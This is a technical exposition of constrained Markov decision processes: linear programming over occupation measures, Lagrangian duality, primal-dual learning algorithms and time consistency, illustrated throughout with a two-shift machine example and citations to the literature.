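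With no bounds, every corner of the feasible set corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy. With M bounds, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. For 1,000 states and 3 bounds, such a policy randomises in at most 3 states. Keith Ross proved a limit of this kind for long-run averages in 1989. Feinberg and Shwartz extended it to discounted problems with countably many states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), and noted that several special cases were already known.

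A policy that randomises in only one state may still do so every time it returns there. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also proved that there is an optimal policy that becomes deterministic and stationary after some finite time, and whose earlier randomisation adds at most M actions. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves their algorithm for finding such policies by studying how the optimal stationary policy changes with the bound.

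Suppose the machine runs forever with β = 0.9 and the manager allows 0.75 expected discounted breakdowns. The stationary solution runs fast with probability 0.75 in every shift and loses 7.5 in discounted output. The operator can match both the expected breakdowns and the lost output while randomising only once, by running slow in the first two shifts, slow with probability 20/27 in the third, and fast forever after. The expected discounted number of slow shifts is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 20/27 = 2.5, as under the stationary policy.

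Under the stationary policy the machine breaks in 7.5% of shifts forever, whereas under the other it breaks in 10% of shifts from the fourth onwards. The second policy's early caution offsets its permanent risk later because discounting gives the first shifts the most weight. If the long-run rate matters, the constraint should bound that rate directly.

A policy can do almost as well without a coin. Running slow in shifts 1, 2, 6 and 45, and fast in all the others, satisfies the bound and loses about 7.501. Borkar mentions this way of interleaving policies over time and calls it "time-multiplexing".

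### Drawing a policy once

The operator can choose a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it for the whole run, instead of randomizing along the way. For the 0.15 limit, choosing between "always fast" and "fast, then slow" with equal probability gives (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 expected breakdowns and (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 in expected lost output. With M bounds, a mixture of at most M + 1 deterministic stationary policies is enough. Denardo and colleagues show that these policies can be listed so that each differs from the next in only one state, and they give an algorithm for constructing the list.

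The probabilities in the draw usually differ from those of the repeated coin. In the example of the two-state machine, suppose the operator always runs it fast after a clean shift and tosses a fair coin after each breakdown to choose between slow and fast. To get the same occupation measure from one draw, the operator must choose "slow after every breakdown" with probability 0.52 and "always fast" with probability 0.48. Always running fast leads to more breakdowns, so that policy needs a probability below one half to supply half of the visits to the state after a breakdown. The formula of Denardo and colleagues calculates these probabilities by dividing x(s, a), under the original policy, by the number of visits that s would receive if the policy always took a there.

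A draw at the start has a practical drawback, even though the averages are equal. Under the limit of 0.75 discounted breakdowns, the operator could choose "always fast" with probability 0.75 and "always slow" otherwise. The expected number before the draw is 0.75, but in three cases out of four the operator then follows a policy with 1 expected breakdown, knowing that it exceeds the limit. This may be acceptable for a fleet of a hundred machines with independent draws, but it is hard to call the limit a safeguard for a single machine.

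*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) extends the result to much larger models with undiscounted total costs, in which the process can end in a costless final state. Under some policies the process may never reach that state, which makes the expected number of steps infinite. If the costs are non-negative and such policies are not optimal, a mixture of at most M + 1 deterministic stationary policies still solves the problem under mild further conditions.

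Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, consider d expected totals in models where the time to the end is finite on average, with tails that shrink uniformly over all policies. They show that for any policy, optimal or not, there is a stationary policy that achieves the same d totals and chooses at random among at most d + 1 actions in each state. This limits the number of actions in each random choice but not the number of states where the policy randomises.

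The coin is unnecessary when the model is atomless, which means that no single state ever has positive probability at the start or after a transition. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give a new proof that deterministic stationary policies can achieve every combination of expected totals in such models. Suppose the machine's state includes a temperature, measured with unlimited precision, that has no effect on breakdowns. The operator can run fast whenever the temperature is below its median, which works just like a fair coin. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) use an earlier version of the theorem to prove that constrained problems of this kind have deterministic optimal policies, even with unbounded rewards. The result helps less with a controller that records temperature in whole degrees, since each reading then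 has positive probability.

### When no policy meets the bounds

Some bounds are impossible to meet, in which case the linear programme has no feasible solution. To check a single bound d, one can minimise the constrained cost and compare the minimum with d. If each slow shift broke the machine with probability 0.001, the minimum would be 0.002 expected breakdowns, and no policy could meet a stricter limit.

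Several bounds can conflict even if each is achievable alone. Suppose the manager wants at most 0.15 expected breakdowns and at most 1 in lost output. Lost output plus 30 times the expected breakdowns equals 6 under every policy, because the two speeds tie at that weight. Meeting both limits would require this sum to be at most 1 + 30 × 0.15 = 5.5, so no policy can meet both. A solver can produce weights like these to prove that the bounds conflict, but it cannot determine which limit the manager should relax.

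### Problems without discounting

Without discounting (β = 1), the flow equations can have solutions that no policy achieves. If a process can never reach a certain state, and one action keeps it in that state forever, then any number of visits satisfies the state's equation, because the visits appear equally on both sides. A requirement of at least five inspections could then be satisfied in the equations by inspections in a state that the process never enters. Piunovskiy and Zhang note that the true number of visits under a stationary policy is the smallest solution of its equations. When all costs are non-negative, these false visits do no harm because they cannot lower the total cost. They can do harm when a requirement sets a minimum, because that amounts to a negative cost.

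Long-run average costs cause a more serious problem. The unknowns are the fractions of time that the process spends on each state-action pair. They add up to 1, and the flow into each state equals the flow out, but these equations don't include the starting state. This is harmless if every stationary policy leads to a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that the process keeps revisiting and never leaves, but it can cause problems if there are several.

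Suppose the machine averages 0.1 breakdowns per shift when running fast, and the operator can convert it permanently to slow running, which prevents breakdowns but loses 3 in output per shift. The manager allows 0.05 breakdowns per shift in the long run. The programme's solution assigns half the time to each condition, for an average loss of 1.5. However, its equations force the fraction of time spent converting to zero, because the machine never returns to fast running. Normalising these fractions to obtain a policy therefore gives "never convert", under which the machine breaks down at twice the permitted rate.

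No stationary policy achieves the reported 1.5. If the operator converts with any positive probability before each shift, the machine eventually becomes slow for good, and the average loss is 3. To achieve 1.5, the operator has to toss a fair coin once, on the first day, and either convert or never convert, which requires remembering that the toss has taken place. With a discount factor of 0.9, a stationary policy is enough, because converting with probability 1/11 before each shift divides the discounted total equally between the two conditions. Hordijk and Kallenberg's programme handles several classes by adding a second set of unknowns, which restore the connection with the starting state by tracking the flow from it to the class where the process settles. Under constraints, the solution may still require a policy that uses time or memory.

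### Estimated probabilities

The programme also requires the transition probabilities. If they are unknown, one can estimate them from samples and solve the programme with the estimates. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, use the programme's corners to reduce the number of samples required. A learner can often reject a policy quickly if it is clearly worse than the best one. Randomised policies can be arbitrarily close to the best, but there is a gap between the best corner and the next best. Jiang and Ye's algorithm identifies an optimal corner and then solves only the equations that define it. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε, whereas earlier worst-case guarantees grow as 1/ε².

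The improvement is mostly of theoretical interest for now. For problems without constraints, Jiang and Ye's bound grows with the fourth power of the number of states, while the best worst-case bound grows linearly. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Jiang and Ye's bound is smaller only if ε is below about 10⁻⁸. The guarantee also allows the learned policy to exceed each limit by ε.

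### Insisting on a deterministic policy

A hospital or a regulator may refuse a policy that chooses actions at random, but the best deterministic policy is harder to find. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic stationary policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every problem of this class in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

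The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once and return to its start. The n nodes are the states and the links are the actions, with no randomness in the moves. A deterministic stationary policy chooses one outgoing link at each node. If it returns to the starting node every k steps, the discounted number of visits to that node is 1 + βᵏ + β²ᵏ + …, or 1/(1 − βᵏ). If it never returns, the number is 1. The policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when k = n, which is when the expected discounted visits are both at least and at most 1/(1 − βⁿ). Deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets these two bounds is therefore the same as deciding whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

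Randomisation makes the problem easy by allowing solutions that are useless for finding a cycle. A randomised policy can mix a short loop, which returns too often, with a route that never returns, and so meet the required average without visiting every node. The linear programme finds such mixtures quickly. Deterministic policies are isolated corners of the original polytope, and the bounds usually cut between them, as the limit of 0.15 does for the machine. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* uses the connection in the opposite direction. It searches for Hamiltonian cycles among the corners of a set of occupation measures, and shows that extra constraints can remove many of the corners that do not correspond to cycles.

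NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and small problems can still be solved. The two-shift machine has only four deterministic Markov policies, so the operator can check them all. But 20 states with 10 actions each give 10²⁰ deterministic stationary policies. For larger problems, a designer can add yes-or-no variables that force a single action in each state and use an integer-programming solver, which may take a very long time. The designer can instead start by solving the linear programme. Its optimum is a lower bound on the cost of every deterministic policy, so it shows how much the ban on coins could be adding to that cost. For the machine, the ban doubles the expected loss from 1.5 to 3 if the operator also has no memory.

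## Solving with Lagrange multipliers

The linear programme has an unknown for every state-action pair and needs every transition probability, so it is impractical for very large or unknown models. The alternative is to replace the bound with a penalty on each unit of the constrained cost. The size of this penalty is the Lagrange multiplier. With the multiplier fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so the decision maker can use the Bellman equation, or a learning algorithm if the probabilities are unknown. They still have to find the right multiplier, and then the right policy, because several policies are usually optimal at that multiplier.

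### From a bound to a price

Let R be the total of a cost c, and let S be the total of a second cost s, whose expected value must not exceed d. The Lagrangian of a policy π at a price λ ≥ 0 is

L(π, λ) = E[R] + λ(E[S] − d).

Expectation is linear, so E[R] + λE[S] is the expected total of the single cost c + λs. The remaining term, −λd, is the same for every policy. Minimising L for a fixed λ therefore means solving an ordinary MDP with cost c + λs, which has an optimal deterministic policy.

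Let g(λ) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian L over all policies for a multiplier λ ≥ 0. It cannot exceed the constrained optimum, because any policy that meets the constraint has E[S] − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at most its expected cost E[R]. The dual problem is to choose λ to maximize this lower bound. Each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ and g is the lowest of these lines, so g is concave and hill climbing from any starting λ leads to its maximum. There is one multiplier per constraint, however many states the model has.

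Take the two-shift machine with at most 0.15 expected breakdowns, and let F be the expected number of fast shifts. The expected lost output is 3(2 − F) and the expected number of breakdowns is 0.1F, so

L = 3(2 − F) + λ(0.1F − 0.15) = 6 − 0.15λ + (0.1λ − 3)F.

The best policy again switches from "always fast" (F = 2) to "always slow" (F = 0) at λ = 30, so g(λ) is 0.05λ for λ below 30 and 6 − 0.15λ above it. It reaches its maximum of 1.5 at λ = 30, which matches the linear programme's value. This multiplier is the rate at which the limit trades off against output. Each extra 0.1 of a breakdown allows one more fast shift and saves 3.

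### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the constrained optimum and the highest value of g. The gap is zero for the machine because policies may randomise.

Let v(d) be the lowest expected cost under the bound d. If we toss a coin at the start to choose between the best policies for two bounds, the expected values of R and S are averages of those of the two policies, weighted by the coin's probabilities. So v at a weighted average of the two bounds is at most the same weighted average of v at each bound, which makes v convex. For the machine, v(d) is 6 − 30d for d up to 0.2 and zero for larger d.

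At any point inside its domain, a convex graph has a line that touches it and never rises above it. Let −λ be the slope of such a line at d. A policy with E[S] = x has cost at least v(x), which is at least v(d) − λ(x − d), so its Lagrangian with multiplier λ is at least v(d). This holds for every policy, so g(λ) ≥ v(d). Since g(λ) also cannot exceed v(d), the two are equal.

The argument fails without randomisation. If the operator must use a deterministic Markov policy, the lowest loss within the 0.15 limit is 3. But g stays the same, because deterministic policies already attain the minimum for every value of the multiplier. The gap is then 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

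For finite models, the duality gap is zero by linear programming duality. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proved this for countably many states under suitable conditions. Two decades later, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for continuous states and actions with discounted, bounded rewards, using the same convexity argument and Borkar's result that the occupation measures form a convex, compact set.

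The theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers all randomised policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities in every state, they show that the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − β). This bound can still be large. With β = 0.99, ε = 0.01, rewards of at most 1 and a multiplier of 10, it is 11, when the largest possible total reward is 100. They also concede that most networks in use are less flexible than this assumes, because these networks output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance. A single bell curve cannot represent a policy that chooses a very slow speed or a very fast one with equal probability.

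Their algorithm also requires a learner that gets close to the global optimum for every choice of Lagrange multipliers, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. The theorem assumes a single transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about the model creates a duality gap.

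### Slater's condition

The touching line can be vertical if d is the smallest value of E[S] that any policy can achieve. In that case, no finite multiplier enforces the bound. Slater's condition excludes this case by requiring a strictly feasible policy, one with E[S] < d. For the limit of 0.15, "always slow" is such a policy, since its E[S] is 0.15 below the limit.

Suppose instead that the machine can run at any speed u between 0 and 1, loses 3(1 − u) in output per shift and breaks with probability 0.1u². If the manager allows no breakdowns, the only feasible speed is 0, so the constraint has no slack. For any multiplier λ above 15, the speed that minimises 3(1 − u) + 0.1λu² is 15/λ, which is never zero. The duality gap is still zero, since g(λ) = 3 − 22.5/λ approaches the optimum of 3 as λ grows, but no finite λ attains it. With finitely many states and actions, v is piecewise linear,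 so a finite multiplier that attains the optimum always exists if any policy meets the bound.

The condition also limits how high the price can be. Suppose a policy has expected cost C and slack ζ, so that E[S] = d − ζ. At the optimal price λ*, its Lagrangian C − λ*ζ is at least v(d), so

λ* ≤ (C − v(d)) / ζ.

For "always slow" this gives (6 − 1.5)/0.15 = 30, which is exact. Before solving the problem, the operator knows only that v(d) is at least zero, which is enough to bound the multiplier by 6/0.15 = 40. *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, 2023) calls the largest possible slack the Slater constant and uses it to measure how hard the problem is. When this constant is small, the multiplier may be very large and take a long time to find.

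*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes strict feasibility as a mild condition, because people usually know a strictly feasible policy in advance. The assumption is less safe when a learner estimates the probabilities as it goes. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) point out that there may be no policy that meets the bounds in the estimated model, even for long periods. Their algorithm instead looks for any model within the statistical margin of error that has a policy meeting the bounds, so it does not need strict feasibility.

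### Mixing two deterministic policies

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, showed how to get from the right Lagrange multiplier to an optimal policy when there is one constraint. They maximised a long-run average reward under a limit on a long-run average cost. They assumed that there are finitely many states and that the process can reach one particular state from every other state under any deterministic stationary policy. The method is the same when the objective is a cost to be minimised.

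As the multiplier rises, the constrained cost of the best penalised policy never increases. Let policy 1 be optimal at a multiplier λ₁ and policy 2 at a higher multiplier λ₂, and let Rᵢ and Sᵢ be the expected values of policy i's main cost and constrained cost. Then R₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ R₂ + λ₁S₂ and R₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ R₁ + λ₂S₁. Adding the two inequalities gives S₁ ≥ S₂. So there is a critical multiplier at which the constrained cost passes from above the bound to below it.

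At the critical multiplier, two deterministic policies are optimal for the penalised problem. One is the limit of the optimal policies for smaller multipliers and has a constrained cost at or above the bound, while the other is the limit for larger multipliers and has a constrained cost at or below it. If neither meets the bound exactly, the controller chooses between them at random at every step, with fixed probabilities. Both policies use only actions that attain the minimum in the Bellman equation, so every such mixture is also optimal for this multiplier. The constrained cost changes continuously with the probability of choosing the first policy, so some probability meets the bound exactly.

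This mixture also solves the constrained problem. Any other policy that meets the bound has a penalised cost at least as large as the mixture's and a constrained cost no larger, so its expected R cannot be lower.

For the machine, the two policies at the critical multiplier of 30 are "always fast", with 0.2 expected breakdowns, and "always slow", with none. Choosing "always fast" with probability 0.75 and "always slow" otherwise gives 0.15 expected breakdowns. Beutler and Ross report in a note added in proof that randomising in one state is enough, which also follows from the corners of the linear programme.

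*Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) proves the corresponding limit of one randomisation per bound for long-run averages with countably many states. With a single bound, *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that a round-robin policy can replace randomisation. If the machine runs forever with a limit of 0.075 breakdowns per shift, the operator can run it fast in three of every four shifts.

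The right bias is harder to find when there are several states, because the coin changes how often the process visits each one, so the cost of the mixture is not the weighted average of the two policies' costs. Beutler and Ross also warn that a mixture can be worse than both policies, even if the two have the same average, unless both satisfy the Bellman equation. For example, one policy may prescribe a terrible action in a state that it never visits, which does no harm until the other policy leads the process there.

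The tie in the machine example at a multiplier of 30 is an instance of a general result. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, the penalised problem must have a tie at the right multiplier, because the penalised problem always has a deterministic solution too. They illustrate this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. At each step the agent can stay in a region or return to the base, but it cannot stay in the base. The optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at every step. Rewarding visits to the two regions leads to the wrong behaviour at every setting of the rewards except one, where all policies tie.

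### Adjusting the price step by step

A primal-dual algorithm searches for the policy and the price together. For one bound, it works as follows.

1. Choose a starting price λ, a step size η and an upper limit U for the price, which Slater's condition can supply.
2. Improve the policy for the cost c + λs, either by solving this MDP or by taking a single learning step.
3. Calculate E[S] under the new policy, or estimate it by running the policy.
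4. Change the price to λ + η(E[S] − d), but keep it between 0 and U. The price rises if the policy breaks the bound and falls if there is slack.
5. Return to step 2.

If step 2 finds the best policy, E[S] − d is the slope of g at the current multiplier, so step 4 moves the multiplier towards the value that maximizes g. But solving a new MDP after every change to the multiplier takes a lot of computation. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) replaces the full solution with one policy update and adds a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one.

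For the machine, suppose that step 2 finds the best policy exactly, the multiplier starts at 1 and η is 100. "Always fast" exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the multiplier rises by 5 per round until it reaches 31. "Always slow" is now best and is 0.15 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 15, to 16. It then repeats the cycle 16, 21, 26, 31 forever, with three rounds of "always fast" followed by one of "always slow". A smaller η keeps the multiplier closer to 30, but the policy still switches between "always fast" and "always slow". Whenever the operator stops the algorithm, the last policy either exceeds the limit or loses 6 in output.

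Yet the averages over a cycle are exactly right, with 0.15 breakdowns and a loss of 6/4 = 1.5. To see why averages converge in general, let eₜ be E[S] − d in round t, and let R* be the constrained optimum. The policy in round t minimises the Lagrangian at λₜ, so E[Rₜ] + λₜeₜ ≤ R*, and its excess cost is at most −λₜeₜ. Squaring the price update gives

λₜ₊₁² ≤ λₜ² + 2ηλₜeₜ + η²eₜ².

Summing this over T rounds shows that the average of −λₜeₜ is at most ηG²/2, where G is the largest size of eₜ, plus a term that vanishes as T grows. A small step size η therefore keeps the average excess cost small. Every violation raises the multiplier, so as long as the multiplier stays below U, the average violation is at most λ_{T+1}/(ηT), which also vanishes as T grows. In a version of this proof that Liu works through, reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds that grows as U²/ε².

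The average here is over policies, so the operator uses it by drawing one round at random and following that round's policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy and that the bound holds only on average over the draw. In a small model, the operator can instead average the occupation measures and normalise them to get a single stationary policy. This is difficult with neural networks because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, averaging the networks' parameters does not average their policies.

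Taking only one learning step per round can make the swings larger, because the policy lags behind the multiplier. In an experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues on the three-region problem, the multiplier that penalizes neglect of one region passed the critical value after about 382,000 training runs. The policy did not switch until about 390,000, and the multiplier kept rising in between.

The 2021 paper shares all four of its authors with the 2019 zero-gap paper, which claimed that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution. The 2019 proof shows that the value of the dual problem comes close to the optimum, but not that the last policy does, and the 2021 paper states that in general it does not.

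Oscillation occurs mainly at intermediate bounds, where a constraint is most useful. *ReLOAD* (2023) argues informally that extreme bounds seldom cause it, because one of the two costs then dominates and the problem is almost an ordinary MDP. For example, the operator always runs the machine fast if the limit is 0.2 or more breakdowns, and always runs it slow if the limit is zero.

### Making the last policy usable

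One remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the current multiplier as part of its state, and they keep updating the multiplier while the policy runs. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it records the accumulated shortfall. Suppose the endless machine is limited to 0.075 breakdowns per shift and the multiplier is updated after each shift. A breakdown raises the multiplier by 0.925η and a shift without one lowers it by 0.075η, so it takes about 12 clean shifts to cancel out one breakdown. Under their assumptions, the long-run average meets the bound with probability 1, not just in expectation, but this doesn't limit the number of breakdowns in any particular week.

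Other methods change the problem so that the last policy itself converges. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) treats the policy and the price as opponents in a game, because fixing even the optimal price does not reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP. Several methods add an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness with weight τ. For the machine, the best probability of running fast at price λ is then

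f = 1 / (1 + exp((0.1λ − 3)/τ)).

f now falls smoothly as λ increases, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at λ = 30, so each λ has exactly one best policy. With τ = 0.1, a λ of about 28.9 gives f = 0.75 in both shifts, which meets the limit of 0.15, and λ converges to this value with a step size of 10. A smaller τ distorts the original problem less, but makes the curve steeper and requires smaller steps. The bonus also gives every action a positive probability, so it is unsuitable if some action must never be taken.

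Lu and colleagues combine this with a small quadratic penalty on the multiplier λ, with weight μ. The penalty makes errors from early rounds fade instead of adding up, but allows a constraint violation of roughly μλ. With both weights proportional to the target error ε, they prove how many policy-gradient evaluations are enough for the last policy to come within a constant multiple of ε of the optimum and of satisfying every constraint. The last column below ignores constants and logarithms.

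| Policy updates per price change | Growth in evaluations | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to nearly solve the MDP | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Two, from a good initial policy | 1/ε²·⁷⁵ | About 300,000 |
| One, from a good initial policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 10 million |
| One, from any initial policy | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion |

Lu and colleagues report that another 2026 method for several bounds needs about 1/ε⁶ evaluations, and that a 2024 method for finite horizons needs about 1/ε¹⁰. Many earlier proofs, including the one for the other 2026 method, also assume that the process can start in any state, an assumption Lu and colleagues do not need. On a test problem with one state and two actions, much like the machine, their method converged while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating.

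These rates are upper limits for models with finitely many states and exact policy evaluations, so they don't predict the training time of a neural network. The last policy may also exceed the bound slightly. Liu describes the usual correction, solving the problem with a tighter bound. If the error is at most 0.01 breakdowns, the operator can aim for 0.14 instead of 0.15. With a multiplier of 30 per breakdown, this margin reduces expected output by 0.3.

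## When the best plan changes partway through

In an MDP without constraints, a policy that solves the Bellman equation is optimal from every state, so a decision maker never has a reason to abandon it partway through. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, call this property time consistency, a term from economics. The property can fail when an expected cost is bounded, and the plan that was best at the start may then look needlessly cautious, or reckless, from a state it leads to.

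### One decision, two answers

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed this in an example with a single decision. The process runs forever, and some of its states are bad. The controller wants the highest average reward, but the expected long-run frequency of bad states must not exceed 0.125. With probability 0.5, the process enters chain 1, a set of states that it never leaves. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the controller sends it permanently to either chain 2 or chain 3.

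| Chain | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Frequency of bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Cautious choice at y | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Better-paying choice at y | 20 | 0.1 |

From the start, a plan to choose chain 3 has an expected frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit. Choosing chain 2 gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, exactly the limit, so the controller cannot choose chain 3 even with a small probability. But a controller who started at y with the same limit would choose chain 3, because 0.1 is below 0.125 and the reward is twice as high.

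With long-run averages, the conflict arises only if the process can settle into different recurrent classes. If it always settled into the same one, the starting state would not affect the average. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, note that research on learning under constraints commonly assumes a single class, which hides the problem. With discounted totals or totals over a finite horizon, the early steps count, and the same conflict occurs in much simpler models.

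The two-shift machine is one of them. When the expected number of breakdowns can be at most 0.15, an optimal plan is to run fast in the first shift and toss a fair coin before the second. Suppose the operator reconsiders after the first shift.

| Limit for the second shift | After a clean shift | After a breakdown | Expected breakdowns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Fair coin | Fair coin | 0.15 |
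| 0.15 again | Fast | Fast | 0.20 |
| 0.15 minus the breakdowns so far | Fast | Slow | 0.19 |

Applying the limit afresh allows a fast second shift, which adds only 0.1. Subtracting the actual breakdowns from the limit also fails. After a clean shift, the operator still has the full 0.15 and runs fast. After a breakdown, no policy can meet the limit, and running slow is the best option left. The original plan relied on the unused allowance from clean runs to offset breakdowns in other runs, but the operator has now used that allowance for a fast shift.

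### A different bound at each state

Haviv attributed the problem to the form of the constraint and recommended sample-path constraints instead. These require the long-run frequency of bad states to stay within the limit with probability 1. A run with few bad states can't offset one with many, so a policy that meets the constraint from the start also meets it from every state it can reach.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied that the original plan stays optimal at y, but under a different bound. Chain 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected frequency, which leaves 0.025 for the runs that reach y. Half of all runs reach y, so the bound there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and only the cautious choice meets it. Chong and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every state the plan can reach, assuming a suitable Lagrange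 multiplier exists. The same multiplier then works at all of these states. In the example, chain 3 gives 10 more reward than chain 2 and adds 0.05 to the frequency, so any multiplier of at least 10/0.05 = 200 makes the cautious choice optimal.

They also concede that this is not entirely satisfactory, because a controller at y knows the process will never enter chain 1, yet chain 1 is the reason for the stricter bound. They cite the optimisation researcher Alexander Shapiro, who requires that decisions not depend on scenarios we already know cannot happen.

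A changed bound can also be absurdly loose, as in the "squander or save" example. A person wins the lottery with a small probability ε, and the expected frequency of being broke must not exceed 0.3. A winner can squander the money or save it. Someone who doesn't win can buy a yacht, which raises the frequency to 0.4, or go without, which keeps it at 0.2. The plan is to go without, which leaves 0.1 of the allowed frequency unused in almost every life. For a winner the bound becomes 0.2 + 0.1/ε. With ε = 0.001 this is 100.2, which has no effect because a frequency cannot exceed 1. Under the optimal plan, a winner therefore squanders everything. Being broke is no easier to bear for a winner than for anyone else, but winning is so rare that a winner's outcome barely affects the average.

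Sample-path constraints forbid this, but they leave Haviv's own example with no feasible policy, because half of all runs end in chain 1, where the frequency is 0.2. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the decisions control, which means applying the limit only in chains 2 and 3. The controller then picks chain 3 whether it plans at the start or partway through. But the expected frequency from the start is again 0.15, so this replaces the original requirement instead of meeting it. That is reasonable if the limit is a standard for judging the controller's choices, but not if 0.125 is a cap on total harm, because harm from bad luck still counts towards the total.

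Misra and colleagues object to any safety guarantee that changes with past outcomes, and give each state its own multiplier. Their algorithm also picks the higher-reward chain, although they calculate that this has a frequency of 0.15 from the start. The algorithm is consistent, but it doesn't solve the problem they set out to solve.

### Carrying on after bad news

The lottery winner has a counterpart in robotics. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a rover must cross a cave through one of two tunnels, keeping expected wheel damage to at most 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage of 10. A sensor reports on the terrain and is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The two readings are equally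 likely, so always taking tunnel A gives an average of exactly 5, which meets the limit. The optimal plan therefore sends the rover into tunnel A even when it is probably rocky and tunnel B is safe.

Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It is the correct solution to the stated problem, since the lower damage after clear readings offsets the higher damage after rocky ones. Banning randomized plans does not prevent it, because the plan in the example is already deterministic.

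Replanning does not reliably help either. In a simplified version of the cave, always taking tunnel A earned 12, and committing to tunnel B would have earned 10. A rover that set out on the first plan and replanned along the way earned about 6. Replanning lowered the reward in five of six test problems. In a small rock-sampling task, the reward fell from 10.4 to 1.7, and the expected cost of the steps already taken exceeded the limit in 78% of runs, up from 51%.

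The remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history. The expected cost of past steps plus the expected cost of future steps must never exceed the original limit. Coin flips are no longer needed, because each action a coin might select must satisfy the limit by itself. The method had no violations in any of the six problems, as its definition requires, but its effect on reward varied. It earned 11.8 against 12.0 in one rock-sampling task and 6.6 against 10.8 in another. For the machine, each fast shift would count as 0.1 under this rule, so a limit of 0.15 would allow only one, and the expected loss would double from 1.5 to 3.

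### Handing each next state an allowance

The bound of 0.05 at y came from a plan that was already known. Dynamic programming can find the plan and the later bounds together. Piunovskiy describes a method by Chen and Blankenship in which the state includes an allowance d, the expected constrained cost that the controller may still incur. At each step the controller chooses an action a and also an allowance d′(s′) for each possible next state s′. With c₀ for the main cost and c₁ for the constrained cost, the Bellman equation becomes

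V(s, d) = min { c₀(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, d′(s′)) }

where the minimum is over all actions and allowances that satisfy

c₁(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) d′(s′) ≤ d.

V is infinite if no policy can stay within the allowance. If randomisation is permitted, the controller can also pick at random among several such choices, as long as their average stays within d.

For the machine, suppose one shift is left and the allowance d is at most 0.1. The operator runs fast with probability 10d and loses 3 − 30d on average. With two shifts left and an allowance of 0.15, running slow first loses 3 and leaves enough for a fast second shift. Running fast first uses 0.1 and leaves 0.05 on average, for a loss of 3 − 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, so fast is better. The operator can divide the 0.05 in any way that satisfies

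0.9 × d′(clean) + 0.1 × d′(breakdown) = 0.05.

Equal allowances after a breakdown and after a clean shift give the fair-coin plan. Setting the allowance after a breakdown to zero leaves about 0.056 after a clean shift. This gives the linear programme's plan, which rules out double breakdowns at the same loss of 1.5. A designer can also cap the allowance of every next state, which would stop the lottery winner from receiving an allowance of 100.2.

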